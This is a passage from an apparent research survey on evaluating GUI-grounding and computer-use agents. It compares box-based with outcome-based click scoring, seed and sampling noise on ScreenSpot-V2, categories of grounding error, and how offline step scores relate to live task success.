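3. It classifies the effect as a move to another page, a new window, a request to change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change or nothing.
4. It blocks page changes and data changes before they go through, and reloads the page after any click that had an effect, so that every click starts from the same state.

Two clicks have the same outcome if their records match, for example if both would open the same address. The probe tests nine points inside each element's box, one just outside each edge, and a grid of points across the whole page. In total, this makes roughly 700 to 1,000 clicks per page.

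Yuan and colleagues ran the probe on their own copies of Gitea, a site for storing and discussing program code, and Oscar, an online shop. They counted a target as a disagreement if another element had the same effect, if at least 10% of its box did nothing, or if clicks just outside the box still worked. They found disagreements for 17.7% of 4,970 targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar.

Most disagreements involved a second element with the same effect. On Gitea, the largest group was duplicate links, such as the ID and description of a code change, which both open that change. Labels that activate a checkbox or text field came next. Dead areas were much rarer and affected 2.6% of Gitea's targets.

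The probe is sometimes wrong. The team checked 30 disagreements by hand and found that 28 were real. In one of the other two, the "Delete" links for three different items all opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated them as equivalent even though each would delete a different item. Excluding every match of this general type still gives a disagreement rate of about 16%.

### What the rejected clicks did

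A disagreement between box and outcome matters only if models click where the two disagree. The team therefore had three models predict clicks for 3,586 instructions on Gitea and 1,147 on Oscar, and ran every click through the probe.

| Application and model | Box accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Clicks outside the box that were outcome-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 130 (20.5%) |
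| Gitea, GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 135 (19.9%) |
| Gitea, Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 128 (17.6%) |
| Oscar, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34 (34.0%) |
| Oscar, GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 43 (38.1%) |
| Oscar, Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 33 (29.7%) |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea and one in three on Oscar had exactly the same effect as clicking the target. The 130 clicks in the first row are 3.6% of all the instructions, but accuracy rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box did not have the expected effect. Most of those are probably measurement errors, since even a click at the exact centre of the box failed to reproduce the expected effect 1.9% of the time. The true gain may therefore be somewhat larger than two points.

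Outcome scoring raised accuracy when an instruction fitted several elements with the same effect, but not when the elements had different effects. On 193 Gitea items of the first kind, the models scored between 28.5% and 35.2% under the box rule, about what picking one of the matching elements at random would give, and between 90.7% and 100% by outcome. On another 301 items, of the second kind, they scored between 29% and 35% under both rules, so outcome scoring still counted a click on the wrong lookalike as wrong.

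The wording of the instructions accounts for only a small part of this effect. Each original instruction named a type of element, such as a link, button or checkbox, and the text on it, so it applied equally well to every element of that type with the same text. To test whether this ambiguity explained the result, Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions as things a user might ask for, such as going to the admin configuration page. About one in ten rewrites was unusable, and box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points. The share of rejected clicks that were outcome-correct went from 19.2% to 14.3% on Gitea and from 34.0% to 34.8% on Oscar.

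### A blind audit of ScreenSpot-V2

ScreenSpot-V2 consists of still images, so a program can't try out the clicks. The team instead collected clicks that 11 models had placed outside the box. Eight of these models were variants of one 3-billion-parameter model. The team judged a random sample of 360 clicks without knowing which model had made each one. Two outside reviewers independently judged 60 of the 360 and agreed with each other on all but one.

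Of the 343 clicks the judges could decide on, 22 (6.4%) would have had the same effect as clicking the target. Nearly all of these were on web pages, where the share was 14.4%. The share was about 1% on both phones and desktops, where most controls have a single clickable area. ConClick, a separate project that Yuan and colleagues cite, used a vision-language model as the judge and estimated that at most 6% of clicks on other elements were valid alternatives.

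The low figure for desktops also suggests that ScreenSpot-Pro scores need little correction of this kind, because that benchmark uses desktop programs. GPT-6 Astra is marked wrong on 7.3% of its examples, about 115, and duplicate links can hardly explain most of those errors.

For the three strongest models in the audit, 20.6% of rejected clicks were outcome-correct, compared with 2.9% for the 3-billion-parameter models. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so outcome-correct clicks make up a larger share of their rejected clicks. The samples are small, and the figure for the strongest models could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 32%.

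The audit also gives a corrected score for each model. GTA1-7B scored 93.4%, which leaves 6.6% of clicks outside the box. The judges found 8 of its 30 decidable misses to be outcome-correct, so the estimate is:

93.4 + 6.6 × 8/30 = 95.2%

This correction of 1.8 points is the largest of the 11, and the smallest is 0.2 points. It is based on only 30 clicks, so GTA1-7B's corrected score could be anywhere from 94.1% to 96.3%.

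### What a one-point lead shows

A correction of one or two points matters on ScreenSpot-V2 because models' scores are now close together. Yuan and colleagues went through 29 recent papers and found 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size. The median gap was 1.15 points, or about 15 clicks out of 1,272.

| Source of difference on ScreenSpot-V2 | Size in percentage points |
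|---|---|
| Median gap between a new model and the best earlier one | 1.15 |
| Correct clicks that the box rule counts as misses | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Training the same model again with another seed | up to 1.3 or 2.6, depending on the reward |
| Margin of error from the choice of test items, for two 7–8B models | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of two rewards, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The first reward produced statistically significantly better results than the second with one seed, and significantly worse results with another. Someone who had trained only once with each reward could have published either result in good faith. None of the 29 papers reports how much its ScreenSpot-V2 score varies between training runs.

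The margin of error in the last row comes from the limited size of the test. GTA1-7B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.3 points, but a different sample of similar items could easily produce anything from a 1.8-point lead to a 1.3-point deficit.

More seeds and more test items would reduce both kinds of noise, but not the error from the box rule, which counts the same correct clicks as misses every time. This error can change the ranking because the estimated corrections differ between models, by as much as 1.5 points. On Oscar, where the team could test the clicks directly, GTA1-7B trails Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.2 points under the box rule but leads by 0.3 when clicks are scored by their outcome.

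A one-point lead on ScreenSpot-V2 means that one trained copy of a model hit about 13 more rectangles than another, which is very weak evidence that the method behind it is better. In 21 of the 38 comparisons that the new model won, its lead was no larger than the effect that reversed when the seed changed. Larger leads are more trustworthy. For example, UI-Venus-1.5-8B's 2.9-point lead over GTA1-7B is still an estimated 1.7 points after correction. However, the seed figures come from short training runs of a small model, and larger models may vary less.

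Reporting a margin of error is not difficult. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GroundCascade got 42 more answers right than the better of its two main models did with zooming alone. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady report the gain as 2.7 points, with a range of 1.6 to 3.8. They note that the range doesn't account for their having chosen among several combinations of models.

### Rewarding equivalent clicks in training

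Reinforcement learning for grounding usually also uses the box rule, so a model can miss out on reward for a click that works. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this does harm. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 Gitea items, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. One version was rewarded only for clicks inside the annotated box, and the other was also rewarded for clicks on an equivalent element.

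Averaged over three seeds, the two versions were within a quarter of a point of each other on all four test sets, and neither was consistently better. The models had little left to learn from the extra reward. On 96 test items where several matching elements had the same effect, the untrained model already achieved the right outcome 92% of the time, and every trained model did so 100% of the time with either reward. The models trained with the box reward did not learn to prefer the annotated copy, probably because the instruction doesn't indicate which copy the annotator chose. The extra reward might still help with larger models or longer training, but in this experiment the box rule made the scores less accurate without making training worse.

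## Kinds of grounding error

A click that misses the Save button may have landed a few pixels outside it, or on a Save As button that the model chose by mistake. Box accuracy counts both as misses, but they have different causes and need different fixes. The table sorts grounding errors by cause.

| Error | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Right element, imprecise point | The click lands just below the Save button | A sharper or enlarged image |
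| Wrong element that looks similar | The model clicks "zoom out" instead of "zoom in" | An enlarged image, or a description that mentions the difference |
| Instruction that fits several elements | "Sign in" on a page with two such buttons | A fuller description, or a question to the user |
| Misread spatial relation | The model clicks below "Email" instead of above it | A description that names the target itself |
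| Hidden target | The Paste command lies under another window | A different action first, such as moving the window |
| Missing target | "Open Firefox" on a screen without Firefox | Refusing to click, then a new plan or a question to the user |

*Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) classifies errors more coarsely, as "biased", "misleading" or "confusion". Du and colleagues trace biased errors to the mismatch between pixel coordinates and the larger patches the model processes, and misleading errors to complex layouts and unclear elements.

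### Where wrong clicks land

Most wrong clicks land on another element, not an empty part of the screen. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten models on five datasets and used OmniParser's detector to identify what was under each wrong click. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of wrong clicks were on another element, compared with 23% to 39% expected for clicks at random places. The detector also marks plain text, so some of these clicks would have had no effect.

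In the team's example, a model is told to review an invoice on a screen with the buttons "Review details" and "Pay now". A click on the background may do nothing, but a click on "Pay now" can start a payment. A more accurate model can still click wrong elements more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B hit more targets than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%), but it also clicked a wrong element more often (38.2% of all examples against 33.0%).

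A click on the wrong element doesn't prove that the model chose that element, because an imprecise click on a crowded toolbar usually hits a neighbouring icon. But two findings suggest that wrong choices are common. For every model and dataset, the most common error was a click on an element outside a zone three times the target's width and height. For a 20-pixel icon, that zone ends only 30 pixels from the centre, so some of these clicks may still have been imprecise. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, several models clicked the same wrong element.

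### The right element but the wrong point

Coarse images and rounded coordinates can both make a click miss the right element, and zooming in usually helps. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent open models on phone screenshots and found an average accuracy of 94.8%. When the targets were shrunk to the size they have in photos from smart glasses, the average fell to 85.4%. Giving the models a second look at an enlarged crop raised it to 92.2%.

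Accuracy also depends on where the target is on the screen. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed three styles of test icon at each of 1,600 grid positions on ten desktop screenshots, giving 48,000 tests per model. All five models had "blind zones", areas where they often missed an icon they could find elsewhere. The zones differed from model to model, and a larger model could have worse ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored below 80% at 46% of positions and averaged 19% there, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored below 80% at 8% of positions and averaged 71% there.

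The blind zones also predicted errors on real tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the models scored 11.3 points lower on average when the target lay in the worst fifth of their grid positions. Those targets might have been harder for other reasons, so the team shifted the screenshots, wrapping anything pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't move the target across the zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than one point.

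Uneven training data is a likely cause, since menus and toolbars appear in some parts of the screen far more often than in others. When Li and colleagues removed all training targets from one region of an artificial dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 77.4% on a test that covered the whole screen. Adding examples in that region raised the score to 94.1%. With real training data, the same remedy scored only about one point higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than moving targets at random did. Zooming may help too, because a crop changes the target's position in the image.

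Changes to the page itself have smaller effects. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models derived from it, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, on 390 single steps from Mind2Web. Each page appeared in four versions: unchanged, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with a new style and button order.

At 70% zoom, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. The team concludes that the models rely on remembered positions, but zooming out also halves each target's area, so lost detail could explain at least part of the drop. The new styles had little effect on average accuracy, but they changed the result of about 15% of predictions, some for the worse and some for the better.

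### Elements that look alike

ShowUI clicked the zoom-out icon when instructed to "zoom in". Lin and colleagues attribute this to visual confusion, since the two icons differ only in a small detail. Enlarging the image could make the difference visible.

Enlarging the image can't help when the icons are identical. In an example from *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026), the instruction was to click the Like button of a video player in the foreground, but UGround clicked the same thumbs-up icon in a background window. Here the description has to identify the window that contains the button.

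Zhang and colleagues tried to eliminate such confusions through training. They collected 4,292 examples in which two models had clicked the same wrong element and added an equal number of ordinary examples. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on this mix to predict the target's coordinates and to give the target a higher attention score than the wrong element. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%.

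Clicks on wrong elements fell from 33.8% to 30.3% of all examples, which accounts for 3.5 points of that 11.3-point gain. The other 7.8 points came from fewer answers that hit no element. On OSWorld-G, by contrast, fewer clicks on wrong elements accounted for 5.1 of the 6.9 points gained.

The team's ReClick method compares the first click with predictions from three enlarged crops. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it lowered the share of clicks on wrong elements by another 4.4 points, a larger drop than the training had produced.

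### Why text is easier to find than icons

An instruction to click "Submit" contains the word printed on the button, so the model only has to find matching text. An icon has no text to match, so the model has to know that a funnel stands for "filter" and recognise the funnel in an image that is often only a few pixels wide.

The description can supply the knowledge instead. OSWorld-G-Refined replaces "Open the filter function for search settings" with an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Xie and colleagues found that models generally scored higher with the refined instructions.

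Words on the screen that match the instruction can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues found clicks on the label "First Name" when the target was the text field below it. On many websites, clicking the label would still activate the field, so the box rule may count some harmless clicks as errors.

SeeClick and ShowUI were both much better at finding text than icons, and the gap was still large in 2025. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-32B hit 63.2% of text targets but only 22.5% of icons. The best current models must have a much smaller gap. GPT-6 Astra misses 7.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro's examples, and icons make up about 38% of the test, judging by how the text and icon scores combine into the overall score. Even if all its misses were icons, it would hit about 81% of icons and 100% of text targets, a gap of 19 points compared with 41 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

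### Instructions that fit several elements

ShowUI also failed on a page with two possible "Sign in" elements, where the instruction didn't indicate which one to use. Another instruction, "view my account", could have meant either of two profile links. A sharper image wouldn't help in either case, because the missing information isn't in the image.

If both elements do the same thing, either click works, even if the box rule rejects one. Otherwise, the model has to guess.

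Tests probably understate how often this happens, because their makers try to remove ambiguous instructions. Crowded screens make ambiguity harder to avoid. In a review of the WinDeskGround test, 4.6% of examples at the easiest level and 15.4% at the hardest had more than one valid target.

The planner can often resolve the ambiguity, because it has the user's goal and can specify "the Sign in button in the top right corner". But it needs a signal that the target is ambiguous, so *EchoPath* (2026) instructs its grounder to return no coordinates in that case. If the goal doesn't show which element is meant, the agent should ask the user, especially before a payment or a deletion.

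### Misread spatial relations

People often describe an element by what is next to it. Wang and colleagues wrote two instructions for each target, one that names it ("Click on 'Submit' button") and one that names a neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

| Model | Instruction names the target | Instruction names a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% |
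| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% |

UI-TARS was trained on huge numbers of labelled elements, but it did worse than the base model with neighbours. That would make sense if its training mainly taught it to match names. GTA1, which added reinforcement learning to UI-TARS, did far better. When UI-TARS wrote out its reasoning first, its drop shrank from 63 to 49 points, but the same step made GTA1 less accurate.

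These results can't show whether a model misunderstood "above" or failed to find the right button for another reason. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) introduces a test designed to separate the two. Its 994 instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element. One instruction might specify the icon to the left of a button and the other the icon to its right, so the correct answer switches between two candidates. The pairs cover seven relations: left or right, above or below, inside or outside, same row or column, nearest or farthest, first or second in a list, and visible or hidden.

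Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 19 models, hit the target on 31% of items. Across all models, most clicks landed on neither of the two candidates. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time if the relation was left or right, above or below, nearest or farthest, or list order. For inside or outside and visible or hidden, it was correct about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the models mostly fail to locate the candidates and misunderstand only some of the relations.

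In another experiment, the model had to choose between the two candidates, each with a number drawn on it. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, so it could interpret most of the relations. The evidence for the other models is weaker, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57% and OS-Atlas 52%, and guessing between two candidates gives 50%.

The low overall scores may partly reflect the test's setup. Every model's accuracy was close to zero on the test's 290 items with real screenshots, yet Claude Opus 4.7 directly hits 57.4% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, which are similarly small. Jahin and Parvez corrected for services that shrink images before the model receives them but still report irregularities in some models' coordinates, so some of the clicks that hit neither candidate may be conversion errors.

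### Hidden targets

Desktop windows often overlap. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues pasted screenshots of real windows onto a desktop background and controlled how much of the target remained visible. They tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, using 585 windows and 1,356 instructions.

The number of windows had little effect, and the three best models still scored between 70% and 80% with as many as 12. Covering the target had a much larger effect, lowering the same models' scores from above 75% when it was fully visible to below 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was visible. In one example, UGround clicked a similar, uncovered icon even though part of the word "Paste" and half its icon were still visible.

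Reviewers found that the annotated rectangle was accurate in only 80% of the hardest examples, compared with 99% of the easiest, but this difference is too small to explain the drop. The test also doesn't let a model move the covering window, which a person would probably do.

When a target is completely covered, below the visible part of a page or inside a closed menu, there is no correct point to click, however sharp the image or good the description. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) instructs its planning model not to act on a covered element until another action has revealed it, for instance by minimising the window in front. When a dialog hides the target during a task repeated from memory, *EchoPath* lets the grounder itself return the position of the button that closes the dialog.

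### Targets that don't exist

Some instructions have no correct click. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) distinguishes instructions that contradict themselves, such as clicking a delete button to save a file, from those that contradict the screen, such as clicking the red button when all the buttons are blue. In both cases, the agent should stop instead of clicking something else.

Most grounding models click even when an instruction can't be carried out on the screen shown. OSWorld-G has 54 such instructions, including one to open Firefox on a screen that doesn't show it. In 2025, Xie and colleagues found that UI-TARS-72B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and OpenAI's Operator refused none of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the most, 21 (39%). *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a test across several platforms, also found that models tend to try to follow impossible instructions.

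Training probably explains much of this, because a model that has almost always had to answer with a location learns to give one every time. *LookAgain* (2026) gives its grounder a separate tool for reporting that an instruction doesn't apply to the screen. It's hard to tell how much current models have improved, because several recent evaluations, including Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ten models, leave out the 54 impossible instructions.

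A task may still be possible when the grounder refuses. For example, Firefox may be in a menu that the agent hasn't opened yet, so the planner should look there first. If Firefox isn't installed, the agent can ask whether another browser will do.

### Misread values

A task can also fail even if every click is right, for example if the agent in the budget spreadsheet misreads 900 as 800 and types the wrong rent. Better grounding could not prevent that mistake, though a sharper image might.

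Misreading text can also cause a wrong click. One OSWorld-G instruction asks for the quantity of the product in the row dated 12/12/14 16:35. A model that misreads the time may click the exact centre of a cell in the wrong row. This looks like confusion between similar cells, but fixing it requires better reading rather than more precise pointing.

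## Success per step and success per task

A user who asks an agent to raise the March rent cares whether the saved file is correct, not how many clicks were correct. Researchers often score the clicks instead, because they can check thousands of single steps against recorded demonstrations without running any software. This method is called offline evaluation. In online evaluation, the agent works in a live environment, and a program or a judge checks the result. The same agent can get very different scores from the two methods.

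### What each metric counts

On Mind2Web, a step succeeds only if the element, the operation and any typed text are all correct. Some offline tests also measure exact path match, the share of tasks in which every action matches the recording. Live task success is the share of tasks the agent completes in online evaluation.

Mind2Web's operation F1, unlike step success, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

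*P* is the share of predicted words that occur in the recorded operation, and *R* is the share of recorded words that occur in the predicted one. If the recorded operation is "type today's gold price" and the agent predicts "type gold price", *P* is 3/3, *R* is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. The same prediction scores zero on step success if the typed text has to match exactly.

*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for choosing among several actions that an agent proposes, reports both element accuracy and step success for GUI-R1-3B, a small agent model. On Mind2Web's new tasks, the model pointed at the right element in 46.4% of steps but got the whole step right in 38.3%. In the other roughly 8% of steps, it found the right element but chose the wrong operation or typed the wrong text.

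Live task success also depends on how many steps the agent may take. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for OSWorld-Verified, a test in which agents operate a real Ubuntu desktop. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43.9% with a limit of 50. Most of the tasks need more than 15 actions, so the lower limit rules out success on many of them however well the agent clicks. Raising the limit to 100 steps didn't help (41.5%).

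### Three completed tasks with imperfect scores

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains its metrics with three short phone tasks. The agent completes all three but never follows the recorded steps exactly.

| Task | How the agent differed from the recording | Steps with the right location | Steps with the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for today's gold price | It typed "Gold Price" instead of "Today's Gold Price" | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
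| Switch on night mode | It went through an extra settings page | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Add a black tea latte to the cart | It searched for "Black tea Latte" instead of "Latte", then clicked the drink at a different place in the results | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If only the location has to match, 7 of the 10 steps are correct, and one of the three paths, the search for the gold price, is correct from start to finish. If the text also has to match, 5 of the 10 steps are correct and no path is fully correct. Live task success is 3 of 3 because the agent reaches the final page each time.

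Whether some of these mismatches count as errors depends on the F1 threshold. Wu and colleagues accept a text only if its F1 is greater than 0.8. "Gold Price" against "Today's Gold Price" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which makes F1 exactly 0.8, so the step fails. It passes under the protocol that Fan and colleagues use, which requires an F1 of at least 0.5. So does "Black tea Latte" against "Latte", which scores exactly 0.5.

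In the night-mode task, one detour makes two steps count as wrong. The evaluation compares each of the agent's actions with the recorded action at the same position, so the extra page shifts every later action. If the agent had received the recorded screenshot at each step, it would have started the third step on the right page and might have gotten only one step wrong.

Reaching the final page is a lenient criterion in that it doesn't test whether the agent stops at the right point. An agent that reaches the page and keeps clicking still counts as successful.

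The metrics also differ on the full test, which has 2,689 tasks with an average of 4.8 steps. The test uses Mobile3M, a map of app pages that records where each action leads, so an agent can leave the demonstrated path and still reach a real page. BacktrackAgent, which checks its own actions and retries those that look wrong, got the location right at 84.9% of steps. It got every location right in 43.3% of tasks, and every location and text right in 33.5%. It reached the final page in 54.1% of tasks.

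Agents that perform similarly on individual steps can differ much more in how often they complete whole tasks. ReachAgent, the best earlier agent in the comparison, was 1.6 points behind BacktrackAgent on step location but 7.6 points behind on task success.

### How offline scores overstate ability

An ordinary offline test returns the agent to the recorded path after every mistake and gives it a history of the recorded actions instead of its own.

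Suppose the agent in the budget spreadsheet clicks the electricity bill instead of the March rent. The next recorded screenshot still shows the March rent selected, because that is where the person clicked. The agent then types 950, clicks Save, answers the dialog and stops, all as in the recording. It gets four of five steps right, or 80%. In a live environment, the same five actions would overwrite the electricity bill and save the damaged file.

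The rules for counting a step as correct can raise the score further. Fan and colleagues document several such rules in the GUI-R1 protocol, which they follow for six sets of recorded steps.

The first is a wide tolerance for clicks. A click counts as correct if its distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen size. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that allows a click up to 269 pixels too far left or right, or 151 pixels too high or low. The accepted area covers about 6% of the screen. If the spreadsheet's rows are 20 pixels high, the click on the electricity bill, one row below the March rent, counts as correct, and so would a click seven rows away, although the box rule would reject both.

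The protocol also doesn't check the name of the action. An answer with a suitable point counts as correct even if the agent chose to hover there or declared the task finished. Some answers count as correct even though the scoring software can't read them as an action. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model, often copied parts of the prompt into its answer or used the wrong format. The software couldn't read an action in 2,345 of the model's answers to scored steps, but 486 of these counted as correct because they contained an acceptable point or text.

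Step success excludes steps with neither a target nor a text, such as stopping, waiting, going back or pressing a key, which make up about 9% of the steps in the evaluation. Stopping is a small share of all steps, but an agent that can't stop may undo finished work or use up its step limit. Some models are bad at recognising when to stop. On AgentNetBench, an offline test that Wang and colleagues built from recorded desktop tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct on 50.7% of actions with a screen position but recognised the end of a task only 3.1% of the time.

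GUI-R1's scoring script also drops an action type from the total if an agent gets every action of that type wrong, a quirk that Fan and colleagues removed. An agent that got 80 of 100 clicks right and none of 50 scrolls would score 80% instead of 53%. The quirk changed only one of the step success scores they checked on the complete test sets.

There can be good reasons to leave steps out. Qu and colleagues, who built HyperTrack, also skip steps where the model or the test doesn't support the recorded or predicted action. Otherwise, a model with no command for opening an app would lose points for lacking that command rather than for poor judgement. But step success scores from two tests are comparable only if both tests leave out the same steps.

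Even with the wide tolerance, models rarely get every step of a task right. GUI-R1-3B's average step success over the six test sets was 60.7%. On one of the six, the complete AndroidControl test with high-level instructions, it got every step right in only 8.6% of 1,393 tasks. For the whole-task figure, Fan and colleagues did include steps such as stopping and waiting, and required the right action type for them.

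### How offline scores understate ability

A recording contains one way to do a task, but there are usually others. Besides clicking an equivalent link or label, an agent can take a different action. To book a flight, it might press a search button, type a destination into the search bar or open a page of suggested trips. If the recording contains only one of these, an offline test marks the other two as errors.

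*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counted the valid actions at each step of 508 recorded tasks in 66 phone apps. Two language models first suggested actions that could reasonably move each step forward. Human annotators added missing actions and removed wrong ones, and three people then voted on each step. On average, each step had 2.95 valid actions.

The team concludes that a test that accepts only one path could wrongly reject a valid action up to 66% of the time. This figure is 1 − 1/2.95, the rate expected if the agent picks among the valid actions at random. Agents probably favour the obvious route, which is also the one a person is most likely to have recorded. In practice, scoring against a single path lowered agents' results by up to 16.1 percentage points, a smaller but still large effect.

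MobiBench accepts any valid action and then continues along the original recording. If an agent opens the settings page on its way to night mode, the test can count the step as correct, but the next screenshot shows the display page and the history lists the recorded click instead of the agent's own. The test never checks whether the agent could have continued from the settings page. This shortcut seems to do little harm, since MobiBench's evaluations matched those of human evaluators 94.7% of the time.

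The problem with accepting only one answer is especially clear for scrolling. An agent usually scrolls because nothing on the current page helps, and there may be several sensible places to look. On Mobile3M, BacktrackAgent matched the text part of recorded scrolls, which includes the direction, only 55.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for clicks. Wu and colleagues note that the recorded exploration may not be the only valid one, so some of the mismatches are probably not errors.

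In a live environment, an agent can succeed by any route that completes the task, whereas a fixed recording can match only one route. For example, one OSWorld task is to reopen the last closed browser tab. Wang and colleagues' agent did this with a single keyboard shortcut in some runs and through the history menu, which takes many steps, in others.

Live agents can also correct their mistakes. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on largely the same tasks in Chinese phone apps, both offline and on real devices.

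| Model | Step success, offline | Exact path match, offline | Task success, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three did better live than their offline path-match scores would suggest. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to being able to explore and go back after a wrong step in live runs, whereas a single mismatch offline fails the whole task.

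The comparison has weaknesses. The live test uses only 86 of the 109 offline tasks, because the team dropped tasks with login problems. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had failed all 23 dropped tasks offline, its offline path match on the other 86 would be about 37%, close to its live score. That assumption is extreme, but the gain would shrink even if the model had only done worse on the dropped tasks than on the rest. The UItron models in the live test had also received extra reinforcement learning that the offline versions lacked. GPT-4o judged the live attempts from their screenshots, and it may have passed some that failed.

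*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) introduced SeeAct, an agent that completed 50% of tasks on live websites when given perfect grounding. The paper reports a significant gap between offline and live results and attributes it largely to the variety of plans that can complete one task.

### Keeping the agent's own history

Live tests could correct for offline scores that are too high or too low, but they take a lot of work to build and maintain. Someone has to write a check for each task, which often requires detailed knowledge of how the app stores its data. Im and colleagues point out that an app update can break a check without anyone noticing, and that advertisements or pop-ups can change a run. Many live tests therefore cover only a few simple apps. Offline scores would still be useful if they reliably predicted which agents do well live.

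Qu and colleagues tried to make the prediction better with what they call semi-online evaluation. In an ordinary offline test, the history comes from the recording and may lack the reasoning that the model would have written at earlier steps. The semi-online version works like this:

1. The model receives the recorded screenshot and predicts an action.
2. If the action exactly matches the recording, the history for later steps keeps the model's own action and reasoning.
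3. If it doesn't match, the history contains the recorded step instead.
4. Either way, the test moves on to the next recorded screenshot.

The model keeps its own notes but is still never shown the result of a wrong click. The change raised average step success by 0.1 to 3.7 points for eight models. In a separate experiment with GUI-Owl-7B, a specialised agent model, accuracy rose steadily as more of the history came from the model's own correct steps, and the most recent steps helped most.

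### What six models can show

Qu and colleagues tested which score better predicts live results by comparing both with six models' task success on AndroidWorld. The step scores are averages over five sets of recorded phone tasks.

| Model | Step success, offline | Step success, semi-online | Task success, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
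| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

A straight-line prediction from offline scores accounted for 48% of the variation in live scores (R² = 0.48), while one from semi-online scores accounted for 62% (R² = 0.62).

Offline scores leave much of the difference in live performance between individual models unexplained. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest offline score of the six models but completed four times as many live tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored two points higher offline. UI-Venus-Navi-72B scored almost nine points higher than GUI-Owl-7B offline but half a point lower live.

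Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's strong live result may be partly due to its reasoning. In other experiments, Qu and colleagues found that models which reason before acting choose from a wider range of actions and match the recorded action less consistently. When the models got eight attempts at each step, those that reasoned overtook those that didn't. This flexibility can also help in live tasks, where another valid action may work and the agent can try again after a failure.

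The advantage of semi-online scores is based on very little data. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose live score is far below the others, R² is slightly higher for offline scores (0.67) than for semi-online ones (0.65). The paper also gives two different semi-online averages for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.7% and 54.8%. Using the lower one reduces the semi-online R² for all six models from 0.62 to 0.54.

Chance alone could produce larger differences than these. An R² of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of 0.69, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about −0.3 to 0.96. For semi-online scores, it is about −0.1 to 0.98. Data from these six models alone are not enough to establish that either score predicts live success, let alone that one predicts it better than the other.

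More models would narrow those ranges, but part of the mismatch comes from the choice of apps. Two of the five offline collections use Chinese apps, and AndroidWorld uses yet another set. A model that handles one set of apps better than another will do unexpectedly well on tests that use those apps, even if the offline method is sound.

### A steeper relation on desktops

AgentNetBench provides a second comparison, for desktop agents. It contains 100 tasks recorded on Windows and macOS and, like MobiBench, accepts any of several actions as correct at each step. Wang and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on AgentNetBench and on OSWorld-Verified with a 15-step limit.

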